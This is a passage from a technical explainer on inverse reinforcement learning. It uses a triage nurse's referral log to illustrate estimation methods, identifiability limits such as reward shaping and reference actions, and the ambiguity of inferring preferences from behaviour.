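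Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008 and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. That version measured the entropy of whole paths, including randomness in the outcome of each choice, which biased it towards risky actions when outcomes were uncertain. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the operator's choices, so it is better for work such as medicine, where the same treatment can have different results.

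### When one decision affects the next

So far each call has been a separate decision. When today's action alters tomorrow's situation, the analyst has to work out what the operator expected to follow from it. The softmax rule still applies, but the value in it now comes from the soft Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β·Σ *p*(*s′*|*s*, *a*)·*V*(*s′*), where *V*(*s′*) = σ·log Σ exp(*Q*(*s′*, *a′*)/σ).

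The sum in *Q* runs over the possible next situations *s′*, and the sum in *V* runs over the actions *a′* open to the operator there. The terms are:

- *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, which the analyst wants to find.
- *p*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) is the probability of each next situation, which the analyst can often estimate from the log.
- *V*(*s′*) is the value of being in the next situation with a choice still to make. It is a "soft" maximum, slightly higher than the value of the best action there. The excess is at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions, and it disappears as the choice noise σ approaches zero.
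- β is the discount factor.

*Q* appears on both sides of the equation, so the analyst starts with a guess for *Q*, computes the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. Kang proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by β or less. If β is 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 passes.

Suppose the nurse has one appointment left and knows that exactly one more caller will ring after this one. If she refers now, she can only advise self-care to the next caller, which scores zero. If she keeps the appointment, she will have a choice. That choice is worth log(e^1.5 + 1) = 1.70 if the next caller is high risk and log(e^−1.5 + 1) = 0.20 if not. One caller in five is high risk, so keeping the appointment is worth 0.2 × 1.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.50. (The calls are minutes apart, so discounting hardly matters.)

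Her log-odds of referring the present caller therefore fall by 0.50, to 1.0 for a high-risk caller and −2.0 for a low-risk one, so she refers 73% of high-risk callers and 12% of low-risk callers. An analyst who treated these calls as separate decisions would estimate *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, a ratio of 1.5. Her priorities haven't changed. The estimate differs because the analyst has counted the value of keeping the last appointment as part of her dislike of using one.

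To fit weights to linked decisions, the analyst repeats four steps:

1. Choose trial weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation, which gives the model's policy.
3. Work out how much of each feature that policy would collect on average.
4. Raise or lower each weight according to the gap between the observed and expected counts.

Economists estimate Rust's model with much the same loop, called the nested fixed point algorithm. Its drawback is that the analyst must solve the whole decision problem again for every set of trial weights. With the fast solver that economists usually choose, the work for each solution grows with the cube of the number of situations, so doubling the situations multiplies the work by eight.

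### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version returns a probability for every reward, rather than the single set of weights returned by the methods so far. The analyst first assigns each reward a prior, which is its plausibility before anyone looked at the log, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the recorded choices under that reward. A sampling algorithm then draws rewards in proportion to the result. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the answer is.

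This is most useful for small logs. Suppose the nurse has taken only 50 calls and referred 8 of 10 high-risk callers and 7 of 40 low-risk ones. The estimated ratio is 1.9, but a rough 95% range runs from 0.8 to 3.0, and the analyst can't be sure that she would usually refer a high-risk caller. A prior based on other nurses would narrow that range. It would also pull the estimate for an unusual nurse towards those for her colleagues, so the analyst should report how much the result depends on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir showed that maximum margin also has an implicit prior, which assumes that most rewards are close to zero.

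The original Bayesian method also differs from maximum entropy in how it values the future. Rawat and Rust explain that it assumes the operator will always take the best action from then on. In the example of the last appointment, this makes keeping the appointment worth 0.30 instead of 0.50. An analyst who fitted that model to those calls alone would estimate a ratio of about 1.7. The competing explanations of the nurse's inconsistency therefore lead to different weights once decisions affect each other, although they made no difference for separate calls.

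### Estimating choice probabilities first

The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found in 1993 that an analyst can often avoid solving the decision problem over and over. In their method, the analyst first estimates the probability of each action in each situation, without any theory of why the operator chose it, and then infers the rewards from those probabilities.

This works because choice probabilities already contain information about the future. Under the softmax rule, the value of a situation equals the value of any action available there minus σ times the logarithm of that action's probability. When the nurse takes the final call with an appointment left, self-care has value zero, and she chooses it for 18.2% of high-risk callers and 81.8% of low-risk ones. The value of the situation is therefore −log(0.182) = 1.70 with a high-risk caller and −log(0.818) = 0.20 with a low-risk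 one. The soft Bellman equation gave the same values, but here the analyst calculates them directly from the recorded choices. The analyst then averages them across callers to get 0.50, subtracts that from the estimate of *b* and recovers the ratio of 2.

The drawback is greater sensitivity to chance. If the log held only ten such calls from high-risk callers and the nurse referred them all, the estimated probability of self-care would be zero and its logarithm infinite. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by using the fitted model to recalculate the probabilities, fitting again, and repeating both steps. If the estimates converge, the result is the same as the nested method's, usually in less time.

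*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adapts the two-stage idea to logs with too many situations to count. In its simplest form the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, which is any standard program that predicts categories, to predict the operator's action from the situation. Take the logarithm of each probability it gives.
2. Choose a reference action whose reward is known, such as self-care at zero.
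3. Treat the logarithms as if they were rewards. Use repeated regressions to estimate their discounted total for each action, assuming the operator takes that action now and the reference action ever after.
4. Subtract the reference action's total from that of every other action in the same situation. The differences are the rewards.

For separate calls, the third step adds nothing, and the method correctly gives log(0.818) − log(0.182) = 1.5 as the reward for referring a high-risk caller. For linked decisions, the regressions use the next situations recorded in the log, so the analyst doesn't need a separate model of how situations change.

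The reference can also be an average over several actions, such as standard care. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method. DeepPQR did badly when the operator rarely took the reference action or had many actions to choose from. The paper also proves that an analyst who only wants to compare two policies under unchanged conditions can stop after the classifier, because the logarithms alone give the right difference in value. For an audit, the reference is essential, and a wrong one will give wrong rewards that still fit the log perfectly.

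### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods train two programs against each other. A policy produces decisions, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the operator's. The policy then changes so that its decisions are harder to distinguish, and the cycle repeats until the discriminator does little better than chance. The analyst doesn't need to solve the soft Bellman equation or choose features by hand, so the approach can handle images, text and continuous movements.

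In GAIL, the imitation method whose simulated ant failed after losing two legs, the discriminator's score mixes what the expert valued with how the environment behaved during training. Fu and colleagues' alternative, adversarial IRL, divides the score into two parts:

*f*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *g*(*s*, *a*) + β·*h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*).

The function *g* is meant to capture the reward, and *h* to account for the value of moving from one situation to another. The proof that *g* recovers the reward requires that an action taken in a given situation always has the same result, and that the reward depends only on the situation. Triage doesn't meet the second condition, because the nurse's reward for the same caller depends on whether she refers them.

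An action with a known reward can sometimes solve this problem. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, who could stop at any chapter. The researchers set the reward for stopping at zero and treated the text as part of the situation, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of a chapter from their interest in what came next.

Adversarial methods are probably more than the analyst needs for most operators' logs. They usually require a simulator in which the policy can act, and they represent the reward as a neural network, which can't be read as a list of priorities. Liang and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust also report, trained a simple softmax model to reproduce such a network's choices and read the weights from that model. Those weights summarize the network, so they reflect any errors in what it learned about the people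 in its training data.

### Planners who work within constraints

Some operators, such as a manager scheduling a clinic's day or a dispatcher positioning ambulances, choose a whole plan at once, setting many quantities within limits on time and staff. The softmax rule is awkward here because it requires a sum over every possible plan, and there may be billions. Inverse optimization avoids the sum by looking for an objective that makes the chosen plan the best one allowed. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews the method's use in transport, health care and power systems.

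Suppose the manager of the triage service has 400 minutes of clinic time. Fourteen urgent patients need 20 minutes each, and 24 follow-up patients need 10 minutes each. She books all the urgent patients and gives the remaining time to 12 follow-ups. She could have exchanged any urgent appointment for two follow-ups, so her plan is optimal only if an urgent appointment is worth at least two follow-ups to her. On another day urgent appointments take 30 minutes and she books the follow-ups first, so an urgent appointment is worth at most three. Together, the two plans put the value of an urgent appointment between two and three follow-ups.

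The planner's problem here is linear, and Ahuja and Orlin showed in 2001 that finding the objective of a linear problem is itself a linear problem. Standard software solves it quickly, so the analyst doesn't have to compare plans one by one.

Real planners are rarely so consistent. Suppose that on a third day, under the same conditions as the first, the manager books all 24 follow-ups and only 8 urgent patients. No ratio above 2 makes this plan optimal, so the analyst must decide how to measure the misfit. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) compares several measures. If an urgent appointment is worth 2.5 follow-ups, the third day's plan is worth 44 and the best plan 47, so the "suboptimality loss" is 3. The "predictability loss" is the squared distance between the two plans, which is 6² + 12² = 180.

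The predictability loss is the natural choice for forecasting the manager's next plan, but minimising it can take an impractical amount of computing. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues introduced the suboptimality loss because it is much easier to minimise when the objective is a weighted sum. It also seems fairer to the manager, since it doesn't penalise her heavily for choosing a very different plan that is nearly as good by her own standards.

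They also guard against fitting the quirks of a small log by choosing the weights that perform best in the worst case over all data distributions close to the observed one. In their numerical tests, this method often predicted new decisions better than earlier methods did.

### Google Maps and very large rewards

The Google Maps project from the first section applied these methods at a much larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) modelled the world's roads as about 200 million situations, one for each road segment, with the possible turns as actions. Most of the model's 360 million weights were adjustments to the scores of individual road segments. The model added these adjustments to a score that a neural network computed from travel time, distance, road surface and other properties.

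Solving the soft Bellman equation on that scale would be very slow. Barnes and colleagues used the softmax rule only for the first few steps from the recorded route and assumed that the traveller took the best available route after that. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan similarly, in detail nearby and roughly further off. Setting the number of steps to zero, one or infinity turns the method into maximum margin, Bayesian or maximum entropy IRL, respectively.

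Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that the reported 16 to 24% gain in route quality is the relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matched the one travelled. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 43% to 50%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the share of exact matches rose from 45% to 56% in the test cities. Worldwide data for two-wheelers were not available.

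Most of the gain came from the detailed reward. In the test cities, maximum entropy IRL with a simple weighted sum matched 45.2% of car journeys. The same method with the detailed reward matched 50.1%, and the new algorithm raised this only to 50.3%.

The detail helps with directions but makes drivers' priorities harder to learn. In Nottingham, Google's map wrongly treated a gated road as private, although the gate was almost never closed. The fitted reward gave that segment a large bonus, which corrects the map's error and doesn't reflect a preference among drivers. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rewards won't reflect what users want. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, who may have taken a road because the app suggested it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of transport research, cautions that such routes need not reveal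 the preferences of the wider population. No larger application of IRL seems to have appeared since the Google Maps project.

Reward models for language models use the same kind of choice rule. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network to score answers so that the log-odds of preferring one to the other equal the difference between their scores. This is the softmax rule with two actions, as in the nurse's choice between referral and self-care. The main difference is that the people comparing answers know their choices will train a model, whereas the nurse was only trying to get through her calls.

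### Choosing a method

The best method depends on how much data the analyst has, what he knows about the consequences of each action, and whether anyone needs to read the weights.

| What the analyst has | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions and a few features | Maximum likelihood with the softmax rule | Decisions may be more closely linked than they look |
| A small log and good outside knowledge | Bayesian IRL | The prior may decide the answer |
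| Linked decisions, few situations, known dynamics | Maximum entropy IRL or the nested fixed point algorithm | Slow when there are many situations |
| Linked decisions, many variables, dynamics seen only in the log | Classification and regressions | Needs a reference action with a known reward |
| Text, images or movement, and a good simulator | Adversarial IRL | Rewards are hard to read |
| Whole plans made under known constraints | Inverse optimization | May give only a range for each weight |

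The number of rows in a log is a poor guide to how precisely the weights can be estimated. In the triage example, the 36 high-risk callers whom the nurse did not refer account for about two-thirds of the statistical uncertainty in *a*, although they are fewer than 4% of the calls. Another thousand low-risk callers would hardly reduce it. The analyst should count the rarest choices that matter to the estimates before deciding how many weights the log can support.

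Methods that take the dynamics straight from the log save work, but Rawat and Rust point out that they rely on the strong assumption that the operator's expectations matched what usually happened. A new nurse, for example, may not yet know how quickly appointments run out. The analyst also needs an explicit model of the dynamics to predict what operators would do if the consequences of their actions changed.

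For an audit, a short list of features that the operators would recognise is usually the best start. The analyst can then fit a more flexible model to the same log and compare how well the two models predict decisions that were not used to fit either one. If the flexible model does much better, the short list probably leaves out something that influenced the operators, and the analyst should find out what it is before reporting any weights.

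## Which priorities fit the same decisions equally well

More calls narrow the margin of error around the nurse's weights, but even an unlimited log may leave more than one set of weights possible. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would leave only one possible value. Even if the softmax model is right, and the analyst knows exactly how often the operator takes each action in each situation and what tends to happen next, quite different priorities can fit the decisions perfectly.

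### Scale and choice noise

Doubling *a*, *b* and the choice noise together doesn't change the nurse's log, so the first section relied only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) avoids the problem by assuming that the analyst knows the noise, but nobody knows it for a real nurse.

This makes it hard to compare people. The more consistent colleague from the first section might be half as erratic as the nurse or care twice as much about both callers and appointments, and her log would be the same either way.

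Even the ratio depends on the noise being equal for all callers. If high-risk calls are more confusing and the noise for them is 2, the nurse's log-odds of 1.5 imply that *a* − *b* = 3. With *b* still at 1.5, *a* is 4.5 and the ratio is 3. The analyst can't rule this out, because he has only two percentages from which to estimate three unknowns.

### Constant shifts

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any decision, because the softmax rule compares actions within a situation. When calls are separate, the analyst can add a different constant for each type of caller and the decisions still stay the same.

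For a high-risk caller, the nurse's reward was 1.5 for referral and 0 for self-care. Suppose instead that she dreads missing an emergency, so self-care scores −3, and referral scores −1.5 because it uses up an appointment. The difference is still 1.5, so she still refers 81.8% of these callers. But the value to her of facing a high-risk caller, calculated as the soft value from the previous section, drops from 1.70 to −1.30. A manager therefore can't tell from her log whether she would welcome a shift with more high-risk callers.

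### Potential-based shaping

When one decision affects the next, the ratio itself can become ambiguous. Suppose each referral leaves the clinic crowded for the next call, advising self-care leaves it quiet, and the discount factor is 0.9. The nurse doesn't care about crowding, so she refers 81.8% of high-risk callers and 18.2% of low-risk callers whether the clinic is crowded or quiet.

A second nurse dislikes crowding. She assigns a penalty of 1 to each call she takes while the clinic is crowded, and only 0.6 to an appointment. When she refers someone, she also expects a penalty of 1 on the next call, which is discounted to 0.9 today, so the referral's total penalty is 1.5. She makes exactly the same choices as the original nurse, but her ratio is 3/0.6 = 5.

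The general formula for such changes is

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β·E[Φ(*s′*)|*s*, *a*],

where the "potential" Φ assigns any number the analyst likes to each situation. Here Φ is 0 when the clinic is quiet and −1 when it is crowded. For a low-risk caller the rewards are as follows (for a high-risk caller, referral scores 3 more in every case):

| Clinic now | Action | Clinic at the next call | Reward if she ignores crowding | Change from Φ | Reward if she dislikes crowding |
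|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Refer | Crowded | −1.5 | 0 + 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Quiet | Self-care | Quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowded | Refer | Crowded | −1.5 | −1 + 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Crowded | Self-care | Quiet | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Andrew Ng and colleagues described this kind of change in 1999 and called it potential-based shaping. They wanted to give learning programs extra rewards without changing what the programs ultimately learned to do. Because the extra rewards don't change the resulting behavior, someone reading a log of decisions can't tell whether the operator's priorities include them.

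Many other combinations fit too. If the nurse puts a penalty of *c* per call on a crowded clinic, the log fits whenever *b* = 1.5 − 0.9*c*. The ratio is 2 when *c* is 0, and it grows without limit as *c* approaches 1.67. An analyst who is sure that the nurse doesn't enjoy crowding can conclude only that her ratio is at least 2. Economists call this partial identification, because the data and the assumptions narrow the answer to a range.

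The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is the only ambiguity left once the analyst knows the noise, the discount factor and the dynamics. Kang restates their result in IRL terms. It follows from the softmax rule, under which σ·log π(*a*|*s*) equals *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). If two rewards produce the same policy, their *Q* values can differ only by the difference in their *V* values, Φ(*s*), which depends on the situation and not on the action. Since the reward is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − β·E[*V*(*s′*)], the two rewards must differ by Φ(*s*) − β·E[Φ(*s′*)]. A constant shift is the case in which Φ is the same everywhere.

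Cao and colleagues put the result another way. The analyst can choose any value *v*(*s*) for each situation, and exactly one reward will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = σ·log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − β·E[*v*(*s′*)|*s*, *a*].

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The example has four situations (a quiet or crowded clinic, with a high-risk or low-risk caller) and two actions, so there are eight unknown rewards. The log contains only four referral rates, one per situation, which leaves four degrees of freedom in the rewards.

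Setting every *v* to zero makes the reward equal to the noise times the logarithm of the choice probability. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate fits any record of decisions perfectly. It describes an operator who gives no weight to later situations, and Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an operator.

### How far ahead the operator looks

The discount factor is usually unknown as well. In the previous section's example of the last appointment, the same referral rates imply a ratio of 2 (*b* = 1.5) if the nurse gives the next caller full weight, and 1.5 (*b* = 2) if she never thinks about that caller. Values in between also fit.

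The final call can show which value of *b* is right, because there is nobody left to save the appointment for. With *b* = 1.5 the nurse would refer 18.2% of low-risk callers on that call, and with *b* = 2 only 11.9%. Comparing the final call with the earlier one works because her rewards are the same on both but the future differs. Economists often just assume a discount factor, but according to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord proved in 2020 that the data can identify it if the rewards meet certain restrictions and the operator's expectations are accurate.

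The end of a shift can also resolve the ambiguity caused by shaping. On her last call, the nurse who dislikes crowding has no next call to worry about, so she would refer 35.4% of low-risk callers, compared with 18.2% for the nurse who ignores crowding. According to Rawat and Rust, Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that full identification in tasks of this kind, with a fixed end and unchanging rewards, requires the network of situations to be "coverable" and "aperiodic". Roughly, the operator must be able to reach every situation, and the situations must not recur only in a fixed cycle. A nurse is also most tired at the end of a shift, so fatigue could instead explain a jump in referrals.

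### Fixing the reward of one action

The usual remedy in economics is the reference action from the previous section, whose reward the analyst assumes he knows in every situation. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is enough to identify all the other rewards. For the reference action *a*₀, the softmax rule and the Bellman equation together give

*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*₀) + β·E[*V*(*s′*)|*s*, *a*₀] − σ·log π(*a*₀|*s*).

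Each situation gives one equation, in which only *V* is unknown. Because β is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The remaining rewards follow from *V* and the choice probabilities.

Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong reference reward can also lead to wrong predictions. Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for an audit. If the analyst sets self-care to zero in both a quiet and a crowded clinic, he will report a ratio of 2 even for the nurse whose true ratio is 5.

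The assumption about the reference action's reward is most credible when that reward comes from outside the log. In Rust's study of bus engines, the reference action was replacing the engine, which has a price. Self-care is a poor reference action for triage because its reward includes whatever the nurse feels about leaving a possibly sick person at home.

A short list of features has much the same effect. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is easier to identify when it has fewer features. But an analyst who leaves crowding off the list gets a ratio of 2 only because he has assumed that the operator doesn't care about crowding. He should at least refit the model with any plausible feature he left out and check whether the ratio is still identified.

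### Observing the same person under different conditions

Another remedy is to observe the same operator where her actions have different consequences. Suppose the clinic hires more staff, so that referrals no longer crowd it. The nurse who ignores crowding refers callers at the same rates as before, but the nurse who dislikes it now refers 91.7% of high-risk callers and 35.4% of low-risk ones, which shows that she assigns an appointment a penalty of only 0.6.

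Cao and colleagues proved that decisions recorded in two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant. Many rewards fit the decisions from one environment, but the true reward must fit both sets, and the change in dynamics usually rules out the rest. Decisions made under two different discount factors also suffice under suitable conditions.

Rolland and colleagues turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. With *n* situations, the analyst has 2*n* unknown values, one per situation in each environment. He builds a matrix by stacking the blocks

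[ *I* − β₁*T*₁(*a*)  *I* − β₂*T*₂(*a*) ]

for every action *a*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *T*₁(*a*) and *T*₂(*a*) contain the probabilities of moving between situations in the two environments. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix (its number of independent columns) is 2*n* − 1. The one missing column corresponds to the constant shift, which no amount of behaviour can reveal.

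*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward. If the nurse moved to a different triage line where referrals crowded the clinic just as much, her new log would add no information about how she weighs crowding.

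A small difference between environments may be enough in principle to tell two sets of priorities apart, but of little use in practice. Suppose the new staff reduce the chance that a referral crowds the clinic only from 100% to 90%. The nurse who dislikes crowding would then refer 19.6% of low-risk callers instead of 18.2%. Distinguishing her from the other nurse with reasonable confidence would take about 6,000 low-risk calls, compared with about 45 if the crowding disappeared. Rolland and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated dynamics can make the rank misleading.

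When the environment stays the same and only the discount factor differs, the priorities can be fully identified only if the actions lead to sufficiently different situations. The crowding example fails this test because the nurse's advice doesn't affect who rings next. The analyst could still find out how much the nurses care about avoiding crowding by comparing one who thinks ahead with one who doesn't. But he would have to assume that the two have identical priorities, which is hard to defend when those priorities are what he is trying to learn. Following one nurse through a change is more convincing, but one thing at work rarely changes without others changing too. New clinic staff might arrive at the same time as a new referral target, which can affect the nurse's advice in the same way as a concern about crowding.

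#### What no number of environments can show

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of operators or environments can fully identify the reward if part of the situation changes independently of everything else, including what the operator does. They call such a part an exogenous variable. In triage, the next caller's risk is an example.

This is less of a problem for an audit of the nurse than it sounds. The analyst can add any amount to the rewards for high-risk callers without changing her decisions, but he must add the same amount to both referral and self-care, so the ratio of *a* to *b* stays the same. He can't tell from her decisions whether she minds taking high-risk calls.

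### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Some questions have the same answer whichever of the equivalent rewards is true. The table gives the share of low-risk callers that the two nurses would refer after various changes:

| Change | Ignores crowding (ratio 2) | Dislikes crowding (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Each referral costs her 0.5 more | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Each appointment costs her half as much | 32.1% | 23.1% |
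| Referrals no longer crowd the clinic | 18.2% | 35.4% |

Adding a fixed amount to a reward is safe because the two rewards still differ by the same shaping term and so produce the same policy. Halving the cost of an appointment requires the analyst to know how large that cost was, so it isn't safe. The first section's forecast for the evening clinics therefore relied on the calls being separate. The last row changes the dynamics, and the two nurses respond quite differently.

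The analyst can still compare two policies under present conditions. Over a long series of calls the shaping terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting situation, which is the same for both policies. But he can't tell how much better off the nurse would be if the clinic were less crowded, because her decisions fit both a nurse who would gain nothing and one who would be relieved.

Rawat and Rust cite work on more general models by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), which shows that important classes of predictions don't depend on the identifying assumptions, although others can be very sensitive to them. An analyst can check whether a forecast depends on these assumptions by repeating it with several rewards that fit the recorded decisions equally well. If the forecasts disagree, he should report the range.

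### Choosing which conditions to observe

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which environments to observe an expert in, so that the learned reward also works elsewhere. The method starts with observations of the expert in each available environment in turn, until they give a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

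They prove that, after this first stage, the loss from using the estimated reward falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are to choose from. For an environment outside the set, some loss may remain no matter how much data the analyst collects, if the best behaviour there depends on a part of the reward that none of the observed environments reveals.

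In one experiment, they learned rewards from 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The figures are the worst loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100:

| How the method learned | Ten evenly varied environments | Ten unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, with the first stage | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
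| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the environments differed evenly, most of the improvement came from observing several of them, and choosing them cleverly added little. The last two rows weaken the usual argument for IRL, because a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new conditions than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour. A reward fitted to a log from one unchanging service may therefore not predict better than a copy when the service changes.

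Active choice helped more in a test with 100 small mazes. It needed 20 demonstrations to match the results of observing the mazes in turn with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. She then wandered at random, which showed that she valued all the other squares equally.

These results come from small simulations in which the expert followed the softmax rule exactly and the researchers knew how noisy her choices were. A manager also can't rearrange a triage line for the analyst's benefit. A training simulator might make the approach practical, if nurses behave there as they do on real calls.

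A reward can sometimes transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two environments will produce the right policy in a third. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers one observed environment and one known target. According to Villin and colleagues, it gives guarantees for a limited amount of data, provided the data cover the situations that would arise in the target.

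### Bounds on behaviour outside the log

So far the analyst has known what the operator expects each action to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which the analyst can observe the outcome a decision-maker wants but not the causal model behind its choices. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics doesn't depend on how the decision-maker works internally.

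In one example, a system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in its present patients. It must then treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and Treatment 0 for half, so this group contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to Treatment 1's average advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so they could add or subtract as much as 0.6. Treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and an observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

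Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system in several environments can narrow such ranges. If the observer knows that something about the patients will change but not what, he can't rule out any decision.

They also consider a system that pursues something slightly different from the measured outcome, which is closer to the situation of an analyst with a triage log. If the system counts at least 90% of the measured successes as successes, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to the measured outcome, the range runs from −1 to 1, and past behaviour is no guide. An analyst who wants to predict a nurse's choices under new conditions therefore needs evidence about what the nurse wants and what she believes her advice will do, and the triage log may not contain enough of either.

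## What happens when the model of the decision-maker is wrong

Nearly every method so far assumes that the analyst knows how the nurse turns her priorities into choices, usually through the softmax rule. The ambiguities in the previous section arose even though that rule was right. In practice nobody knows exactly how a nurse decides, so the analyst has to infer both her priorities and how she acts on them from a single record of what she did.

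### One log, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the link between a person's reward and her behaviour as a planner *p*, a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain a log with policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can be part of such an explanation, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns π.

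Other explanations do use the reward. For any planner *p* there is a reversed planner −*p* that treats each reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so a person who sensibly pursues *R* behaves exactly like one who wants −*R* but plans as if the reward were *R*.

Each of the nurses in this table would refer 81.8% of high-risk callers and 18.2% of low-risk ones:

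| How the nurse decides | *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the softmax rule | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| By a reversed softmax rule, favouring what she values least | −3 | −1.5 | 2 |
| By fixed percentages, with no priorities at all | 0 | 0 | none |
| By the softmax rule, but a manager counts referrals, which takes 0.75 off her log-odds of referring anyone | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| By the softmax rule, but she exaggerates the value of referring high-risk callers by half | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

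The reversed nurse wants high-risk callers turned away and appointments used up, and she fails at both. Her ratio is also 2, because the minus signs cancel, so an analyst who looked only at the ratio wouldn't notice the reversal. A decision aid that maximized her reward would refer the low-risk callers and tell the high-risk ones to stay at home.

The designer of a decision aid can't avoid this problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever policy the aid follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose that referring a caller might be better than self-care by 2 or worse by 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in either case, and any other rule loses more than 1 in one of the two cases.

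### Why more environments do not help

Observing the same nurse under different conditions removed much of the ambiguity in the previous section, but that approach assumes the analyst knows the planner. When evening clinics halve the cost of an appointment, *b* falls from 1.5 to 0.75 for the ordinary nurse and rises from −1.5 to −0.75 for the reversed one. Both then refer 90.5% of high-risk callers and 32.1% of low-risk ones. The equation −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) holds in every environment, so observing more clinics cannot distinguish the two nurses. The analyst also cannot rule out the nurse with fixed percentages, because she could always have a different pair of percentages for the evenings.

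Decisions made under new conditions can still provide evidence against particular explanations. If the manager's count always lowers the log-odds of referral by 0.75, the nurse with a ratio of 4 would refer 24.5% of low-risk callers in the evenings, not 32.1%. But the analyst has to assume that the reduction stays at 0.75 when the clinics open. If it halved along with the cost of an appointment, the explanations would again predict the same percentages.

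### Why simple explanations do not help either

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Given any planner and reward that explain the log, a short command produces the policy, namely "apply the planner to the reward". No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.
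2. Some empty explanations need only the policy and a little extra code. One pairs a reward of zero with the planner that always returns the policy. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she did and 0 for anything else, which makes every decision perfect. These are among the shortest explanations possible.
3. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as short as the original.
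4. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. This is information beyond the policy itself, so a reasonable explanation is probably longer than the empty ones.

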